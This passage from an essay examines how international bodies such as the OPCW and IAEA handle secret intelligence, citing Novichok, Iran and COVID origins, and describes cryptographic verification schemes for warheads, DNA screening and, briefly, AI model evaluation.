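The German government told members of parliament that it would not answer because doing so could expose the BND's methods and sources and damage the trust of foreign services (Bundesregierung, *Laborursprung des SARS-CoV-2-Virus*, 2025). It added that its refusal neither confirmed nor denied anything. According to Schmitz-Berndt's *Federal Administrative Court* (2025), the court accepted similar reasons, and also accepted that disclosure could have serious economic and political consequences for relations with China. A panel may be able to design a safer way of handling sources, but that would not address this last reason, because a panel can't compensate a government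 for a trade dispute.

The German government has announced no outcome. In February 2026 Maria Van Kerkhove, who leads the WHO's work on epidemic threats, said the organisation still had no government intelligence reports beyond the public ones (Millard, 2026, *WHO urges US to share Covid origins intel*). The WHO had also written to American officials and received nothing, although the Trump administration had publicly adopted the laboratory explanation. The United States had left the organisation by then. In March 2026 Hesse's state government responded to questions about the affair from opposition members of the state parliament by referring them to the federal refusal of July 2025.

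Germany could have told the WHO privately which records to request from Wuhan, without explaining how it knew they existed. But the WHO would still have had to ask China for them, with no more power to insist than before. Such a tip would be much more useful to an organisation with inspectors.

### Two agencies that keep secrets

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, has had inspectors since the treaty took effect in 1997. The treaty's confidentiality annex requires staff to sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The OPCW must give a country 30 days' notice before an employee gets access to confidential information about that country. Documents carry one of three markings, and a commission of member states can hear disputes about leaks.

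The director-general can discipline staff who leak confidential information and, in serious cases, lift their immunity so that a national court can hear the case. The organisation is not liable for the damage. These rules may not reassure chemical companies, whose plants the inspectors also visit, so the treaty also limits what inspectors learn. During a challenge inspection, which one member state can demand of another, the host may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and restrict sample analysis to checking for chemicals relevant to the treaty.

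These rules work best for information that a state has promised to supply about itself. Intelligence about another state is harder to handle, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found. The agency checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. It relies mainly on declarations, inspections and its own samples, but since the early 1990s its board has accepted that it may also use information from member states' intelligence services.

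In 2005 the United States showed the agency documents, reportedly from a laptop smuggled out of Iran, that described work on explosives, a uranium compound and a missile warhead. Iran called them forgeries and objected that it could not answer accusations properly without examining the originals. The agency had received much of the material only in electronic form, and the states that supplied it did not allow the agency to give Iran copies. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director-general, repeatedly asked them to relent.

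Iran's complaint was reasonable. Someone who sees a document only on a screen cannot test its paper or ink, or study it long enough to find small inconsistencies. But handing over copies might have shown Iran who had taken the documents. Iran did produce a 117-page reply in 2008, which accepted some of the names, places and organisations in the documents and mainly criticised their form.

The agency tried to reduce its dependence on any one supplier of information. By 2011 it had information from more than ten member states, as well as its own interviews and procurement records, and judged it "credible" overall because it was consistent. The states' information may not all have been independent, since allied intelligence services exchange reports. In 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb until the end of 2003, but had not gone beyond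 studies and acquiring some technical skills. American researchers said that an archive Israeli agents took from Tehran in 2018 supported the earlier documents, but they saw only the part that Israel chose to show them.

Taking its own samples gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a stronger check on Israel's claims about Iran. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister publicly accused Iran of storing nuclear equipment at a warehouse in Turquzabad, near Tehran. IAEA inspectors took samples there in February 2019 and found particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared. Other governments could then ask Iran to explain the uranium without relying on anything Israel had said.

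The agency has also caught a forgery. Early in 2003 the United States gave it copies of letters that supposedly showed Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Its staff quickly noticed errors, including the signature of a minister who had left office more than ten years before the date on the letter. ElBaradei told the Security Council on 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion of Iraq, that the letters were not authentic. American and British leaders had already used the uranium claim in public. A summary would have hidden the errors in the letters, so international staff need the documents themselves wherever the supplier can accept the risk.

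Neither agency can promise that nothing will leak. In 2012 Iran suggested that the IAEA had exposed a nuclear scientist who was assassinated. The agency denied this and Iran offered no proof, but the accusation shows what a state may fear when it lets inspectors speak to its experts. Such fears were more plausible because member governments had covertly used UNSCOM.

### What the chemists did not know about Novichok

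A body can have good secrecy rules and still receive no secret evidence. The OPCW has a scientific advisory board of 25 experts, who are nominated by member states but serve in a personal capacity. For the 2013 review conference of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the board considered a family of Soviet nerve agents called Novichoks. It reported that it had insufficient information to comment on their existence or properties.

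Several governments knew more about the Novichok agents. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Soviet programme, revealed its existence in 1992 and published what he said were the agents' structures in a 2008 book. German media later reported that the BND had obtained a sample from a Russian scientist in the 1990s and that some allies had learned the formula. In a leaked 2009 cable, the US State Department told its diplomats not to raise Mirzayanov's book and to discourage others from discussing it.

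Governments had good reason to be cautious, because a confirmed formula is more useful to a poisoner than a disputed one. They could have confirmed the formula to the board under the OPCW's confidentiality rules, but the board's members came from many countries, including Russia, and doing so would also have revealed what the governments' spies had obtained.

In March 2018 attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok in Salisbury, England. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after coming into contact with the poison. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and gave its name and structure to member states in a confidential report. Sceptics quoted the board's 2013 statement as a reason to doubt that Novichoks existed. Member states added the agents to the treaty's list of controlled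 chemicals in 2019.

Listing them earlier would probably not have stopped the attack, since the attackers were breaking the treaty anyway, but it might have prepared more laboratories to recognise the poison. The board could also have worded its statement better by saying that it had asked governments for information, naming those that had replied, and explaining that the silence of the others was not evidence either way.

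### Measurements that rivals agreed to share

Governments that will not share their files may still agree to measure something together. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. It took 16 years to come into force, largely because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. Seismologists could estimate the yield from distant recordings, but the same bomb produces stronger signals in some kinds of rock than in others.

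The Americans preferred to measure yield with a cable lowered into a hole close to the bomb, which required access to the test site. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed of the crushing gives the yield. Soviet officials preferred seismic measurements, which they could make from farther away. Both governments had to worry that the cable would also pick up electrical signals from the first moments of the explosion, which could reveal something about the weapon's design.

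In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side used both methods on an explosion in Nevada on 17 August and another at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The two governments had agreed what equipment each could bring, and a device on the cables blocked the unwanted signals. Each team learned the yield but not the design. The governments agreed new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December. Weapons scientists who met through the visits also later worked together to secure Russian nuclear material.

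Political relations were improving fast in 1988, so the treaty can't be credited to the experiment alone. The experiment succeeded because both sides wanted to know the same number and could name the instruments that would measure it. It would not have worked for an open question such as how reliable Soviet warheads were.

Measuring a secret object can reveal more than its owner intended. In July 1989 American and Soviet scientists placed a radiation detector above a nuclear-armed cruise missile on the Soviet warship *Slava*, in the Black Sea, to test whether inspectors could detect a warhead. The detector picked up the warhead, but the detailed spectrum also let physicists identify the uranium and plutonium inside and draw some conclusions about how the warhead was built.

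### Confirming a fact without showing the design

One solution is an information barrier, a computer placed between the detector and the inspector. It analyses the radiation, compares it with agreed limits and shows only a green or red light. American, Russian and IAEA specialists worked on such systems for weapons plutonium from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built one together to see whether a state without nuclear weapons could take part. The host fears that the device contains a hidden transmitter, while the inspector fears that it is rigged to always show green. Both want to examine it, but once the host has used it on a real warhead, the inspector may never get it back to check.

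In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to check that a warhead is genuine without recording secrets about its design. Inspectors would send a beam of neutrons through the warhead and count how many reached detectors on the other side. The pattern of counts would normally give a crude picture of the design, so the host country would secretly load each detector with a starting count, chosen so that every detector would show the same total if the warhead was genuine.

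| Detector | Host's secret starting count | Neutrons through a genuine warhead | Total | Neutrons through a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| B | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 750 | 1,150 |
| C | 850 | 150 | 1,000 | 150 | 1,000 |

With a genuine warhead, every detector reads 1,000, apart from some random variation, and the inspector learns nothing about the design. The inspector can identify the fake because its reading at detector B falls outside that variation.

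The host could cheat by choosing starting counts that suit a fake warhead. To prevent this, the host prepares two supposedly identical sets of detectors, and the inspector decides which goes behind the warhead under test and which goes behind a reference warhead. She has reason to think the reference warhead is real, for instance because she picked it at random from missiles on duty. If the host has rigged one set, that set has an even chance of ending up behind the reference warhead and producing the wrong totals. A cheating host would get through five rounds undetected only about 3% of the time.

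Researchers at Princeton demonstrated the principle in 2016 on arrangements of metal cubes. Testing warheads would be harder because military staff would have to let foreign equipment near them. The method also depends entirely on the reference being genuine, and it checks only the objects the host presents, so a state could pass every test while keeping undeclared warheads elsewhere.

The same weakness would affect a similar check on viruses. SecureDNA, a screening service that Kevin Esvelt helped to develop, already compares encrypted DNA orders with an encrypted list of hazards, so that neither becomes public. In principle, a laboratory in Wuhan could have let a neutral body compare its private virus sequences with SARS-CoV-2 in this way and announce only whether any was a close match. A match would have resolved much of the uncertainty. The lack of a match would have reassured people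 only if they believed that the laboratory had entered every sequence it held, and someone would have had to read the freezer inventories and notebooks that the WHO asked for to confirm that.

For AI, rival governments could agree on a set of test questions, run them on an unreleased model inside a sealed computer and release only the scores. A cryptographic hash of the model could show whether it was the same one the company was using elsewhere. The company would not have to reveal how it trained the model, and the governments could keep dangerous questions about pathogens or warheads out of public view. They would still need to agree on what counted as a dangerous score and how to find models the company had not declared. Large data centres are easier to find than a freezer of virus samples, so undeclared models from the biggest training runs may be easier to detect than undeclared viruses.
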